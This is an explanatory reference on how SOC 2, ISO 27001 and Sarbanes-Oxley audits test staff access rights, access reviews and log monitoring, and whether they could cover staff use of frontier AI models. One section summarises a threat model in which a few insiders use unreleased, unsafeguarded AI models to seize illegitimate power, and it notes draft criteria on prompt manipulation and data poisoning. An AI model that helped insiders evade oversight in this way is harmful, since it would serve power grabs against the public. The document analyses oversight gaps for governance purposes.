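# What SOC 2, ISO 27001 and Sarbanes-Oxley audits test about staff access, and whether they could cover internal use of frontier AI models

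## What do access reviews and outside attestations each consist of?

Access control is the work of deciding which staff can open the systems that hold customer records, payroll, source code and other data, and of checking those decisions afterwards. In an access review, which some companies call recertification, a manager or the system's owner goes through the list of people with access and confirms or removes each person's access. In an outside attestation, an independent firm tests whether the company follows its own procedures and reports to people who cannot check for themselves, such as customers, investors and regulators.

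SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) is a kind of report that accountants write about a service company's systems, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and specialist firms certify organisations against it. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under this US law, auditors of larger listed companies report on the controls behind the accounts. A control is a procedure that a company runs to prevent or detect a specific failure. Controls over staff access are a small part of what each regime covers.

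### One employee's access, from request to removal

A support engineer who joins a company to help customers with broken accounts, for example, needs the internal tool that opens customer records. Her manager files a request, the tool's owner approves it, and an administrator creates her login with only the rights of a support engineer. The request leaves a record of who asked, who approved and when, so an auditor can later compare the approval date with the date the login began to work.

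After eight months she moves to the billing team, so she should gain billing rights and lose her support rights. Companies tend to grant the new rights, because she will complain if she can't do her job. They often leave the old ones in place, because employees have little reason to complain about extra access. When she resigns, the personnel department should notify the administrators, who disable her login, ideally on the day she leaves.

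The access review is meant to catch mistakes made at those moments. Once a quarter, say, the owner of the support tool receives a list of everyone who can open it. Our engineer is still on the list, although she now works in billing, so the owner should mark her for removal. Somebody then has to disable her login to the tool for the review to have any effect.

Suppose she also becomes an administrator of the billing system in her new team. She then has privileged access, meaning rights that let a person administer a system, change its settings or logs, or bypass its ordinary limits. An administrator may be able to create a login without any request, or switch off the logging. Companies therefore tend to check these rights separately and more often, and some grant them only for a few hours at a time. But a privileged-access check, like an ordinary access review, still produces a list of people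 who may do certain things.

A log review is a separate check on what she did with her access. If the support tool writes a log, it holds an entry for each customer record she opened, and people or software examine those entries. Suppose one of the records belonged to her former husband, who had never contacted support. Neither an access review nor a privileged-access check would have caught this, because her original request was in order, her manager had confirmed her access every quarter, and she held no administrator rights at the time. Someone would have had to look at the log, and the log would have had to show which record she opened, not just that she had signed in. The reviewer would also have needed something to compare it with, such as a list of the customers who had asked for help that day.

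The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) has the same divide. One group of criteria covers how a company restricts, provides and removes access, and another covers how it runs its systems and detects deviations, including security deviations. A company can do well on the first and badly on the second, because an access review can be clean however much the people on the list misuse their access.

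### The company, the practitioner and the readers

A company can do all of this itself, but outsiders then have only its word for the result. An attestation engagement addresses this by having an independent practitioner report on whether something the company is responsible for meets stated criteria. The company (the "responsible party") runs the controls and answers for them. The practitioner, in the United States a certified public accountant, gathers evidence and writes the report. Readers use the report to decide how far to trust the company.

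*AT Section 101*, an attestation standard from 2001, sets out the basic rules. It is still in the rulebook of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of listed companies' auditors. SOC 2 engagements follow the AICPA's newer sections 105 and 205, which rest on the same ideas. The company usually hires and pays the practitioner, but *AT Section 101* also allows someone else to do the hiring if the practitioner gets evidence of who is responsible for the subject.

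The company normally has to give the auditor a written assertion that the subject meets the criteria before the auditor gives an opinion. For SOC 2, according to the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, a reference table on the US Department of Labor's website, management asserts that its system description (its own account of the system under examination) matches the system it built, and that the controls in that description were suitably designed. In the fuller kind of report, management also asserts that the controls operated effectively throughout the period. The auditor then gives an opinion on those same points, so the opinion doesn't cover a system that management left out of the description.

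Management also needs its own basis for the assertion and can't rely on the auditor's work to provide it. *New possibilities when performing attestation services* (Journal of Accountancy, 2022) gives the invented example of a day care centre that advertises policies exceeding the legal requirements. When customers and regulators ask for proof, the owner wants an accountant's opinion, but she has no process that would give her a reasonable basis for the claim. She has to settle for a lesser service, in which the accountant carries out agreed steps and lists the findings. A company that had never checked its own access lists would have much the same problem.

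One exception is the "direct examination" that the AICPA (2020) created, in which the practitioner does the measuring and the company need not have evaluated itself first. An accountant can't use one to report on compliance with regulations, a limit the Journal of Accountancy also mentions in its example.

Accountants offer attestation engagements with different levels of assurance. In an examination, the practitioner aims for reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level, and gives an opinion. A review involves less work and provides limited assurance: the practitioner reports whether she came across anything that needs correcting. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner reports findings but provides no assurance. SOC 2 reports are examinations. The opinion covers whether the company met the criteria "in all material respects", so a favourable one leaves room for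 small failures.

The practitioner must be impartial, which the PCAOB describes as being neither an advocate nor an adversary. She must allow for the possibility that management's claim is false, through error or fraud, and collect evidence accordingly. Her job is to test that claim rather than search the company for wrongdoing. She also needs adequate knowledge of the subject. She may bring in specialists if she knows enough to set their objectives and judge whether they met them.

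### What counts as a criterion

An accountant may take on attestation work only if there are suitable criteria for judging the subject. Under the PCAOB's standard, those criteria must be relevant, objective, measurable, complete and available to readers.

Measurability rules out the most criteria. A criterion is measurable if competent people applying it would ordinarily arrive at materially similar results. "Staff access is appropriate" fails, since two auditors could look at the same list and disagree about half of the names. A measurable version would be "The system owner confirms every login at least once every ninety days, and administrators disable rejected logins within five working days." ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, similarly excludes vague descriptions of expectations. However, an easily measured criterion may not closely match what the reader cares about.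 An auditor can check whether the owner confirmed a login within ninety days, but it is much harder to write a criterion for whether he had a good reason to confirm it.

Completeness means that the criteria leave out nothing that would change the conclusion. At a company where software holds the widest access rights, criteria for access reviews that covered employees but not the logins software uses would probably fail this test. Objectivity means freedom from bias, which is a concern when the company under examination writes the criteria. Relevance means that the criteria bear on the question being examined. A rule about password length, for example, has little bearing on whether staff open records without cause.

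The criteria may be public, or the company or the practitioner may set them out in the documents that readers receive. If only certain parties have access to the criteria, the practitioner has to restrict the report to those parties.

Criteria from a body the AICPA has designated, such as the Trust Services Criteria, are suitable by definition. A company or an industry group may also write its own criteria, but the practitioner must then judge whether they have the attributes required of suitable criteria. This reference uses "custom-criteria engagement" to mean one whose criteria were written for a particular purpose. Criteria must be suitable for a review as well as for an examination, so a practitioner who finds them too vague for an examination cannot offer a review instead.

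Many of the Trust Services Criteria used in SOC 2 reports contain the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 engagement, those objectives are the company's commitments to its customers and the requirements of the system, so the benchmark depends partly on what the company has promised. Each criterion also comes with "points of focus", which the AICPA revised in 2022. These are aids to judgment. Neither the company nor the auditor has to address every one, and two companies can satisfy the same criterion with quite different controls.

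According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026), the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed an overhaul of the underlying attestation rules in February and March 2026, which would apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029 if the board adopts it. The AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026) records 23 responses by the close of comments on 30 June.

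### Design, operation and the three regimes

An auditor can test both a control's design and its operating effectiveness. The design is sound if the control would prevent or detect the failure when everyone follows the procedure. The control operates effectively if it worked as designed over a period. The quarterly review of the support tool could fail either test. If the list sent to the owner omits contractors, the design is flawed, and the owner can review the list on time for years without finding a contractor who should have lost access. If the list is complete but the owner skips the spring review because of a product launch, the failure is in operation.

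SOC 2 reports come in two types. A Type 1 report contains an opinion on the design of the controls at a single date. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a period, and it describes the auditor's tests and their results in detail. From a Type 1 report dated 30 June, a customer would learn that the company had a suitable procedure for quarterly access reviews on that day, but not whether anyone had ever carried one out. A Type 2 report for the whole year would include the auditor's tests of the reviews and any exceptions, which are sampled items for which the control did not work as described.

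The three regimes compare as follows.

| | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 404 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues the result | An independent accounting firm | A certification body | The firm that audits the company's accounts |
| Form | Opinion | Certificate | Opinion on internal control over financial reporting |
| Date or period | Type 1: one date. Type 2: a past period, often six to twelve months | Three years from certification, with surveillance audits in between | The last day of the financial year |
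| Who may read it | The company, and outsiders who know enough about the system, such as customers, business partners and regulators | Anyone who sees the certificate; the audit report usually stays private | Anyone, through the company's annual report |
| Voluntary? | Yes, though large customers often insist on it | Yes, though large customers often insist on it | No, for larger companies listed in the US |

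A SOC 2 Type 2 opinion covers past months, while an ISO 27001 certificate is valid for a future period that nobody has yet examined. Readers of a Type 2 report can also see what the auditor tested and what failed, whereas a certificate shows customers only that the organisation passed.

SOC 2 reports are restricted to certain readers because someone who doesn't know how the system works, or what customers have to do on their side, could easily misread them. Accountants also offer a SOC for Cybersecurity examination, which gives any type of organisation an opinion on its whole cybersecurity programme in a report suitable for general use. Management is responsible for every control in that programme, including those run by outside suppliers, whereas in a SOC 2 report it may leave a supplier's controls out of the description.

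### Why the question has reached AI developers

AI developers let their own staff use models that aren't yet public, sometimes with the safeguards removed. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, argued that this creates an unusual kind of insider risk. Abusing power on a large scale has always required many helpers, any of whom might refuse or talk. If AI systems can do the helpers' work, a few insiders with exclusive access to the strongest models could pursue illegitimate ends, even seizing a state, without others in the company or the government knowing. Among other remedies, they propose logging how staff use the models and having people outside the small group that controls the models oversee it. Their argument is a forecast about more capable systems, and it is uncertain how soon a few people could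 do without everyone else. But the insiders they describe include senior people who are authorised to use the models, so the relevant evidence would be in the usage logs rather than the access list.

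## What does a SOC 2 auditor test about staff access and log review?

A SOC 2 auditor tests the controls a company has chosen for itself and judges whether they satisfy the Trust Services Criteria. There are currently 61 criteria, according to Open Security Architecture's reference page *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*. Every SOC 2 report uses the 33 "common criteria", which are enough for a report on security alone. A company can add the criteria for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The common criteria cover staff access and monitoring, so every SOC 2 examination includes both.

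### Criteria and points of focus

Criterion CC6.1 requires the company to put access security software and infrastructure around its "protected information assets". CC6.2 requires it to register and authorise users before giving them credentials, and to remove the credentials "when user access is no longer authorized". CC6.3 requires it to grant, change and remove access according to people's roles, taking into account "least privilege and segregation of duties". Least privilege means giving each person only the rights her job needs. Segregation of duties means splitting a sensitive task between people, so that nobody can, for example, add a supplier and also pay it.

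None of these criteria mentions an access review. In the points of focus under CC6.2 and CC6.3, the AICPA suggests checking "on a periodic basis" for people who have access they shouldn't have. It gives no interval, so the company decides whether to do this monthly, quarterly or once a year. A company could do without reviews if the auditor agreed that it had another dependable way to catch outdated access, such as software that changes people's rights on the day the personnel department records a job change.

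The accounting firms describe this freedom differently. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) explains that the 2022 revision changed only the guidance, not the criteria. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, the company and the auditor should determine whether the controls materially meet the criteria. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* describes the revised points as introducing "new control requirements", which overstates the rule. That description may still be close to what some companies experience, since adopting a suggested control is probably easier than persuading an auditor that you don't need it.

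Under CC7.2, a company monitors its systems for anomalies that indicate malicious acts, natural disasters or errors, and analyses them to decide whether they are security events. In a point of focus for this criterion, the AICPA suggests that detection measures should identify "unauthorized actions of authorized personnel", along with stolen passwords and break-ins.

CC4.1 requires the company to evaluate, continuously or at intervals, whether its controls are in place and working. The AICPA's examples of such evaluations include penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), internal audits and independent certifications such as ISO certifications. An auditor might pick a weakness from an internal audit of the access reviews and check whether anyone fixed it.

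### Testing a quarterly access review

Suppose the company whose support engineer moved to the billing team includes this control in its system description: "Each quarter, the owner of the support tool reviews every login, and administrators disable rejected logins within five working days." An auditor is preparing a Type 2 report covering a calendar year. The AICPA's guide for SOC 2 auditors contains example procedures, as the accounting firm KSM (2023) notes, but auditors have to fit their tests to the specific control. A typical test of this control might go as follows.

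The auditor starts by asking for the list of reviews. There should be four, one for each quarter, and a missing one is an exception in itself. She then picks some of the reviews, perhaps two, to examine in detail.

For each of those, she checks whether the list of users the owner received was complete. The rest of the test depends on this, because the owner can't reject a login he never saw. She asks how the company produced the list and reads the query for filters that would leave out, for example, contractors or logins used by software. She also compares the number of logins in the system's export with the number in the owner's spreadsheet. According to EY, the 2022 points of focus include the completeness and accuracy of the information a company uses in its controls, so an auditor has some guidance to cite if the company objects.

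The auditor often arrives months after the access review, and many tools can show her who has access today but not who had it at the time. She therefore needs the export that the company saved during the review, preferably with a screenshot of the query and the date. She can also pick some current logins that were created before the review and check whether they appear in the export. If one is missing, the owner reviewed an incomplete list.

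Next, she checks that the sign-offs show a date and a decision for each login, and that the person named in the control signed them. If the owner confirmed his own access, she asks who else reviewed it. Suppose he approved all 300 logins in two minutes on the last afternoon of the quarter. A sceptical auditor would ask how he did it, and could cite the AICPA's guidance under CC5.3 that people should perform controls "with diligence and continuing focus". But that guidance is another point of focus, and the control as written requires only a review. Many auditors would probably accept the signature, though it is weak evidence that he considered each name.

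She then checks that administrators disabled the logins the owner rejected. Suppose he rejected nine in April. For each one, she compares the date of his decision with the date an administrator disabled the login. She takes the second date from the system itself, because an administrator can close a ticket without disabling the login. If administrators disabled eight logins within the five days and the ninth after 23 days, the ninth is an exception.

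She records the exception along with the number of logins she tested, and asks the company what went wrong. She would also want to know whether anyone used the login during the extra days. She may test more items to see whether the delay was a one-off. The company can disable the login as soon as she points out the problem, but the exception stays in her report because she is reporting on how the control worked during the year.

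The engineer who moved to billing could keep her old access despite these tests. Suppose the owner recognised her name in April, didn't know she had changed jobs, and confirmed her login to the support tool. The auditor would record no exception for the review, because the list was complete, the sign-off was on time, and there was no removal to trace. The auditor would find the mistake by comparing the list with people's current jobs, but the control's wording doesn't require that. A separate test under CC6.3 might also reveal it, if the auditor took the personnel department's list of transfers and checked whether each person had lost their old rights.

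### Testing administrators' access

The AICPA has no separate criterion for privileged access. It mentions "administrative authorities" in a point of focus under CC6.1, alongside hardware and mobile devices. Least privilege in CC6.3 also applies to administrators, and auditors commonly test administrator access separately because administrators can do more damage.

The steps are the same as for an ordinary review, but a complete list of administrators is harder to get. The support tool, its database and the cloud account that hosts them all have administrators. Someone with no login to the support tool could read every customer record directly from the database. Someone may also hold administrator rights through a group that belongs to another group, and a simple export won't show that person's name. So the auditor asks for a list from each layer. She may want to watch an administrator run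 the query, because the person who produces the list is often on it.

Because administrator rights are technical, the only person who understands them may be the head of the team that holds them. If he reviews a list that includes his own access, the auditor checks whether someone else reviewed that entry.

Administrators can create logins without a request. To find these, the auditor starts with the system's record of logins created during the year and checks that each was approved before it began to work. If she started from approved requests instead, she would learn whether administrators had carried them out, but she would miss any login that nobody requested.

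Where a company grants administrator rights for only a few hours at a time, the auditor can sample these grants and check that somebody approved each one, that the request gave a reason, and that the rights expired on schedule. These records are better evidence than a quarterly list because each relates to a particular piece of work. They don't show whether the administrator used the rights for the stated reason.

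Software can hold administrator rights too. The points of focus in the AICPA's 2020 text already include registering and removing credentials for software, and the 2022 revision encouraged companies to consider system and service accounts (logins that programs use) alongside those of employees and contractors. An auditor who follows that guidance would ask who is responsible for each service account and whether anyone reviews it. If the company's control covers only employees, the auditor has to decide whether that is a design flaw.

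### Testing log review

Companies usually review logs with software rather than having a person read every entry. The software collects the logs and raises an alert when an event matches a rule, such as the creation of an administrator login or twenty failed passwords in a row. An analyst investigates the alert and records the result in a ticket. A company might describe this control as "The security team monitors production systems and resolves alerts within three working days."

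To test this, the auditor usually inspects the monitoring software's settings to see whether it receives the logs and whether its alert rules are on. She then selects some of the year's tickets and checks that an analyst investigated each one, recorded a conclusion and closed it in time. If the analysts escalated an alert, she may follow it into the company's incident process, which CC7.3 and CC7.4 cover.

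These tests can miss a fault that stops alerts from firing. If an administrator switched off a rule in March and restored it in November, the rule would generate no tickets for eight months, and a sample of tickets couldn't include the missing ones. A month without alerts may mean nothing happened or the feed was broken. The AICPA suggests, as a point of focus, that management monitor its detection tools "for effective operation". An auditor can cover this gap by asking for the history of changes to the rules as well as their current settings.

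Even a thorough version of this test would miss the engineer who opened her former husband's record. Opening customer records was her job, so no rule matched and no analyst received an alert. The auditor could find every rule turned on and every sampled ticket in order, and wouldn't normally read the support tool's log to check whether each record was opened for a business reason.

Arguably she should. The AICPA's definition of security includes controls that prevent or detect "misuse of software" and "improper access to or use of" information, and the engineer's conduct fits that description well. If a company has no way to notice such conduct, an auditor could conclude that its monitoring is badly designed, even if its analysts handle their tickets well. Her case would be stronger if the company had promised customers that staff open records only when necessary. The AICPA counts public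 statements, such as privacy notices, among the commitments that a company must meet in a SOC 2 examination. However, CC7.2 concerns anomalies affecting the company's ability to meet its objectives, and an auditor could reasonably decide that one improper look at one record does not affect that ability.

A company could also choose a control that deals with the problem directly. For example, the support manager could compare a week's record openings with that week's customer requests and question staff about any that don't match. The auditor would then check, for a sample of weeks, that the manager made the comparison and followed up. The auditor could also repeat the comparison for one week, which would come close to testing staff conduct. Nothing in SOC 2 prevents this, but the company has to choose the control.

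The privacy criteria come closer to covering the engineer's conduct than the common criteria do. Open Security Architecture summarises one privacy criterion, P4.1, as using personal information only for its purposes. The auditor applies that criterion only if the company has included privacy in its SOC 2 examination.

### Exceptions and the auditor's opinion

In a Type 2 report, the auditor lists her tests and their results, usually in a long table. These rows are invented but follow the usual form.

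| Company's control | Auditor's test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The owner of the support tool reviews every login each quarter. | Inspected two of the four reviews for a complete user list, the owner's decisions and the date. | No exceptions noted. |
| Administrators disable rejected logins within five working days. | For 15 rejected logins, compared the date of the owner's decision with the date in the system. | Exception: administrators disabled one of the 15 logins after 23 working days. |
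| The head of security reviews database administrators each month. | Inspected three monthly reviews and compared each list with an export from the database. | No exceptions noted. |
| The security team resolves alerts within three working days. | Inspected the alert rules and 25 tickets. | No exceptions noted. |

Auditors usually report exceptions even when they conclude that the control worked well enough overall. Management can add a response explaining, for example, that the administrator was on leave and nobody used the login in the meantime. The auditor's opinion doesn't normally cover that response, so readers have only the company's word for it.

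An exception does not automatically lead to a qualified opinion, and there is no fixed number of exceptions at which auditors must give one. The auditor considers whether the company still met the criterion despite the failure. Suppose a company skipped two of its four access reviews. If software also disables leavers' logins on their last day, and the auditor has tested it and found that it works, she may decide that the company met CC6.2 anyway. If the reviews were the company's only way of finding outdated logins, and several people who had left could still sign in, she would probably give a qualified opinion, in which she concludes that the controls were effective except for the matter she describes.

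If the failures are so widespread that "except for" would be misleading, the auditor gives an adverse opinion, which means the company did not meet the criteria. If the company can't supply enough evidence, perhaps because it deleted the logs, she may qualify her opinion or decline to give one.

A control may also go unused during the audit period. If no administrator left during the year, the auditor can't test whether the company removes departing administrators' rights within a day, and she normally reports that there was nothing to test. A reader who counts only the exceptions could easily mistake this for a pass.

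Counting exceptions is also a poor way to compare companies, because each auditor tests against the company's own control. A company that promises monthly access reviews and misses one has an exception, while one that promises a yearly review and does it has none. The auditor must judge whether a yearly review is enough, which rules out the weakest designs, but acceptable controls can still vary widely. Customers therefore need to read the control as well as the test result.

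Readers can do this only with the full report. Companies that want something to publish can commission a SOC 3 report, which also contains an opinion on whether the controls worked. But it doesn't describe the auditor's tests or their results, so its readers would not see the late removal in the table.

### The criteria proposed in October 2026

The AICPA announced a proposed update of the Trust Services Criteria on 28 October 2026, in a news release distributed by Targeted News Service. Its SOC 2 Working Group will take comments until 15 January 2027. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026), in the trade magazine The Accountant, reports that the new criteria, if the AICPA approves them, will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. A separate draft on system descriptions followed in November (O'Bannon,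 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

Under the October draft, the AICPA would combine overlapping criteria, drop some that companies no longer need, add others and make the wording more consistent. The current criteria also apply to other kinds of examination, including SOC for Cybersecurity. KPMG expects a move to criteria written specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3, according to its undated webcast announcement, *The future of SOC reporting*.

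Umesh mentions no change to access reviews or staff monitoring. CC6.2 and CC6.3 seem likely candidates for merging, since both cover removing access and the AICPA suggests a periodic review under each, but this is a guess from the current text. Merging them would have little effect on the tests described here unless the AICPA also moved periodic review from the points of focus into a criterion, which would leave the company less free to skip it.

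The draft does contain new points of focus on AI, which cover AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation (crafting input to make a model misbehave), data poisoning (corrupting the data from which a model learns), training data management, disclosure of AI-generated outputs, and the risks of automated decisions. Most of these concern the reliability of an AI system or attacks on it. An employee who has permission to use a powerful model but uses it for her own purposes is a different problem. A company might address this under AI governance or model monitoring, but "model monitoring" more often means watching for errors and declining performance. Since the AI material that Umesh describes consists of points of focus, a company could probably receive a favourable opinion under the new criteria without recording what its staff did with its models.

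## What does an ISO 27001 certification auditor test?

An ISO 27001 auditor tests controls, but her conclusion is about the information security management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to decide what protection it needs and to keep that protection working. A SOC 2 auditor tests the controls a company has listed and reports on each one.

### A cycle the organisation runs itself

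An ISO 27001 certification auditor checks that the organisation carries out the cycle the standard requires. The organisation must assess the risks to its information, decide what to do about each one and put the chosen controls in place. It must then audit itself, have its top managers review the results, correct any faults and deal with their causes.

The company with the support tool, for example, might list the risk that people who change jobs keep their old access, and choose quarterly access reviews to reduce it. Its internal auditor then finds that the reviews miss job changes, so the managers have the personnel department send the tool's owner a list of transfers. An ISO 27001 auditor would probably count this in the company's favour, because it found the fault and fixed its cause.

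Certifiers work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to audits of any management system, and ISO/IEC 27006-1, which adds requirements for information security (ISO, 2024). National accreditation bodies oversee the certifiers and turn these standards into checklists. Hong Kong's accreditation service covers the information security requirements in its *Management System Checklist* (HKAS, 2025), and its Philippine counterpart covers the general ones in its *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (PAB, 2021).

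Annex A of ISO 27001 lists 93 controls. An organisation compares its own controls with the list to check that it hasn't missed any it needs, and records its choices in its Statement of Applicability. According to HKAS, an organisation could gain a certificate without using any Annex A controls, if it designed its own or took them from elsewhere.

The organisation may also accept a risk. ISO's definition of risk treatment includes "retaining the risk by informed choice". Suppose the company's managers decided that support staff rarely look up people they know, and accepted that risk without adding a control. The auditor could ask them to show that their risk assessment was adequate, as HKAS requires. If they did, she would have little ground for insisting that the company check which records staff open.

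### The access and logging controls

Most organisations use many of the Annex A controls. PAB lists interviews, observation, and review of documents and records as ways for auditors to collect evidence. Auditors work from samples. An annex to ISO/IEC 27006-1 gives guidance on reviewing the Annex A controls, but certifiers don't have to follow it. ISO (2019), a separate specification on assessing controls, also covers blind testing, in which the tester knows little about the system beforehand. A certification auditor would seldom have time for blind testing.

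Five of the 2022 controls matter most here.

**5.15, access control.** The organisation must set and apply rules on who may have access to what. High Table, which publishes a guide for ISO 27001 auditors, advises them to verify that the access policy is "established, documented, and reviewed". An auditor would then compare the policy with a real system. If the policy bars billing staff from support records, she might ask an administrator to show her a billing employee's access rights.

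**5.18, access rights.** The organisation must grant, review, change and remove access rights according to its own policy. The 2013 edition, reproduced in Lullabot's *ISO 27001 Cross-Reference*, had a separate control that required asset owners to review rights "at regular intervals". The 2022 control still requires reviews but leaves the timing to the organisation's policy. The review requirement is firmer than in SOC 2, where the AICPA mentions periodic reviews only in its points of focus. The auditor would typically ask for the latest review and check the access rights of a few people who had joined, moved or left. If she picked the engineer who moved to billing, she would find the old support login.

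**Control 8.2** requires the organisation to restrict and manage the allocation and use of privileged access rights. To check allocation, the auditor takes a list of administrators and looks for approvals and expiry dates. To check use, she might ask how the company would notice an administrator doing something unrelated to his work, and look at activity logs or records of supervised sessions.

**8.15, logging.** The organisation must produce, store, protect and analyse logs of activities, faults and other relevant events. An auditor can ask an analyst to find what a particular person did on a particular day. The auditor can also check whether administrators can delete log entries about themselves, and ask for evidence that somebody analyses the logs.

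The auditor may not see the logs at all. According to HKAS, the certifier asks the client before a certification audit whether any records are too confidential or sensitive to show the auditors. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the system adequately without them. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client arranges access. If it can, the company can be certified without any outsider having read those records.

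**Control 8.16, monitoring activities,** was added in 2022 and requires the organisation to monitor its networks, systems and applications for anomalous behaviour and evaluate possible incidents. The auditor inspects alert rules and tickets, much as a SOC 2 auditor would, and so would probably also miss the engineer who looked up her former husband.

### Two stages, then three years

The first certification audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the company's documents, including the risk assessment, and judges whether the company is ready for stage 2. She also checks that the company is planning and carrying out its internal audits and management reviews. She gives the company a written account of any concerns that could become formal findings later.

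In stage 2, the auditor tests whether the system works in practice and whether the client follows its own policies and procedures. HKAS says one aim is to determine whether the client's declared controls are in place and "effective as a whole". This is a looser test than a SOC 2 auditor's, because she can reach a favourable conclusion about the controls as a whole without publishing a result for each one.

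Someone at the certification body who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. That decision starts a three-year cycle. The certification body must carry out the first surveillance audit, a shorter check that the system still works, within twelve months of the decision, and at least one in each calendar year until the recertification year. Before the three years end, the client needs a recertification audit of the whole system.

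At every surveillance audit, the auditor looks at internal audits, management reviews, earlier findings and changes to the controls, but follows a programme that spreads tests of the controls themselves over the certification cycle. The HKAS minimum list doesn't name access reviews, so an auditor who tested access reviews thoroughly at stage 2 might look at other controls the following year.

Certifiers set the length of the audit mainly by the number of people doing work under the organisation's control. *Typical ISO 27001 certification costs*, a guide by the consultancy IT Governance, reproduces the table from the 2015 edition of the standard. The table gives 5 days for an organisation of up to 10 people, 13 days for 126 to 175, and 15 days for 276 to 425. The guide also lists minimum times about 30% lower. The longest audit on IT Governance's UK page is 27 days, starting at 6,801 people,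 so a company several hundred times larger than the smallest gets about five times as many days.

Under the 2024 edition of ISO/IEC 27006-1, certifiers setting audit time must now reduce the headcount for people who do identical work according to the risk, and may go as low as its square root. In the example in European Accreditation's *Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024, determination of initial number of persons*, 49 technicians count as 7 people. *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2024), from IAF, the international association of accreditation bodies, required certifiers to use the new edition for all clients by 31 March 2026.

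Schellman, a certification body, estimates that each surveillance audit takes about a third of the initial audit time and recertification about two thirds. Under the 2015 table, a company with 300 staff doing varied work would get 15 days for the initial audit, and so about 5 days in each of the next two years and about 10 for recertification. If the auditor spent all of the first 15 days on the 93 Annex A controls, at eight hours a day, she would have about 77 minutes for each. She would have less in practice, because she also has to examine the risk assessment, the internal audits and management's part in the system.

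Headcount is also a poor guide to how much access there is to check, because a small company may have thousands of logins used by software. The certifier bases the starting number of audit days on headcount, but it should also consider the complexity of the systems and the risks, and it can add days for them.

### Major and minor nonconformities

An auditor who finds that the organisation hasn't met a requirement records a nonconformity. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. One late access review would normally be minor. If the organisation had promised quarterly reviews and carried out none for a year, the auditor would probably call it major, because she could no longer assume that the control worked. Several minor nonconformities against the same requirement can also add up to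 a major one.

The auditor must describe the evidence for each nonconformity but may not suggest its cause or a solution. The client has to analyse the cause and propose the correction. Certifiers also may not sell consultancy on management systems or carry out internal audits for their clients, because an auditor who designed the remedy would later be checking her own work. PAB forbids auditors to record a nonconformity as an "opportunity for improvement", a category meant for suggestions, because clients pay for the audit and would have reason to prefer the softer label.

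The consequences depend on when the auditor finds the fault. At the first audit, the certifier can't grant a certificate until it has verified that the client's fix for any major nonconformity works. If it can't verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only has to accept the client's plan to fix it, and can grant the certificate before the client carries out the plan.

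After a favourable surveillance audit, the certifier can keep the certificate in force based on the audit leader's conclusion alone. If she finds a major nonconformity, she must refer it to people outside the audit team, who decide whether the client may keep its certificate. At recertification, the client must fix any major nonconformity before the current certificate expires, or it lapses.

For example, a certifier suspends a certificate if the client has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements, or won't allow surveillance audits. The certificate is invalid during the suspension, which usually lasts no more than six months. If the client doesn't resolve the problem in time, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows it to exclude the failing part of the business.

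### One late review under both regimes

Suppose the owner of the support tool should have finished his second-quarter access review by 30 June but was busy with a product launch. He finished it on 8 August, 39 days late. He found two logins to remove, and nobody had used either since June. The company holds an ISO 27001 certificate and also commissions a yearly SOC 2 Type 2 report.

In October, the ISO 27001 auditor does a surveillance audit and happens to choose the support tool. She sees the date of the last access review and records a minor nonconformity against the company's access policy, which requires a review every quarter. The company finds that only the owner received the reminder, so it names a deputy and has late reviews reported to the head of security. The certifier accepts this plan, and the certificate stays in force. The next auditor will check whether the change worked.

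Customers learn of this only if the company tells them. PAB treats everything the certifier learns about a client as confidential, apart from a few items such as the certificate's status and scope, and the certifier needs the client's written consent to disclose more.

The SOC 2 auditor, covering the same year, picks the second-quarter review as one of the two she tests. In the results column of her report, she writes that the owner completed it 39 days after the quarter ended. One exception like this probably won't keep her from giving a favourable opinion, but every customer who receives the report can read about the late review. She doesn't have to approve a remedy before she issues the report.

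The two results would differ even more if the company had caught the delay itself. An internal audit in July might have found the late review, and the company might have named the deputy before October. The ISO 27001 auditor could then reasonably record no finding, because the company had already done what the standard requires. The SOC 2 auditor would still report the exception if that quarter was in her sample.

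### What a customer can read

An ISO 27001 certificate is often a single page, while a SOC 2 Type 2 report often runs to dozens. The certificate lists the client's name and locations, the standard, the scope, the dates, an identification code, the certifier's name and the version of the Statement of Applicability.

| What the customer wants to know | ISO 27001 certificate | SOC 2 Type 2 report |
|---|---|---|
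| Does the company review access to the support tool? | Not stated | Stated, with the interval, if the company listed the control |
| How did the auditor check? | Not stated | Described test by test |
| Was a review late? | Not stated | Listed as an exception, if the auditor tested that review |
| Does the result still apply today? | Yes, until the expiry date, unless the certifier has suspended or withdrawn it | The opinion covers only the past period |

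A certificate is much easier to use than a long report, particularly for a customer with hundreds of suppliers. Anyone can ask the certifier whether it is still valid. The ISO 27001 auditor also writes a detailed report, which must include information about her samples and her most important observations, good and bad, and the certified company receives a copy. A customer with enough bargaining power could ask for that report before signing a contract, and would then see the late review.

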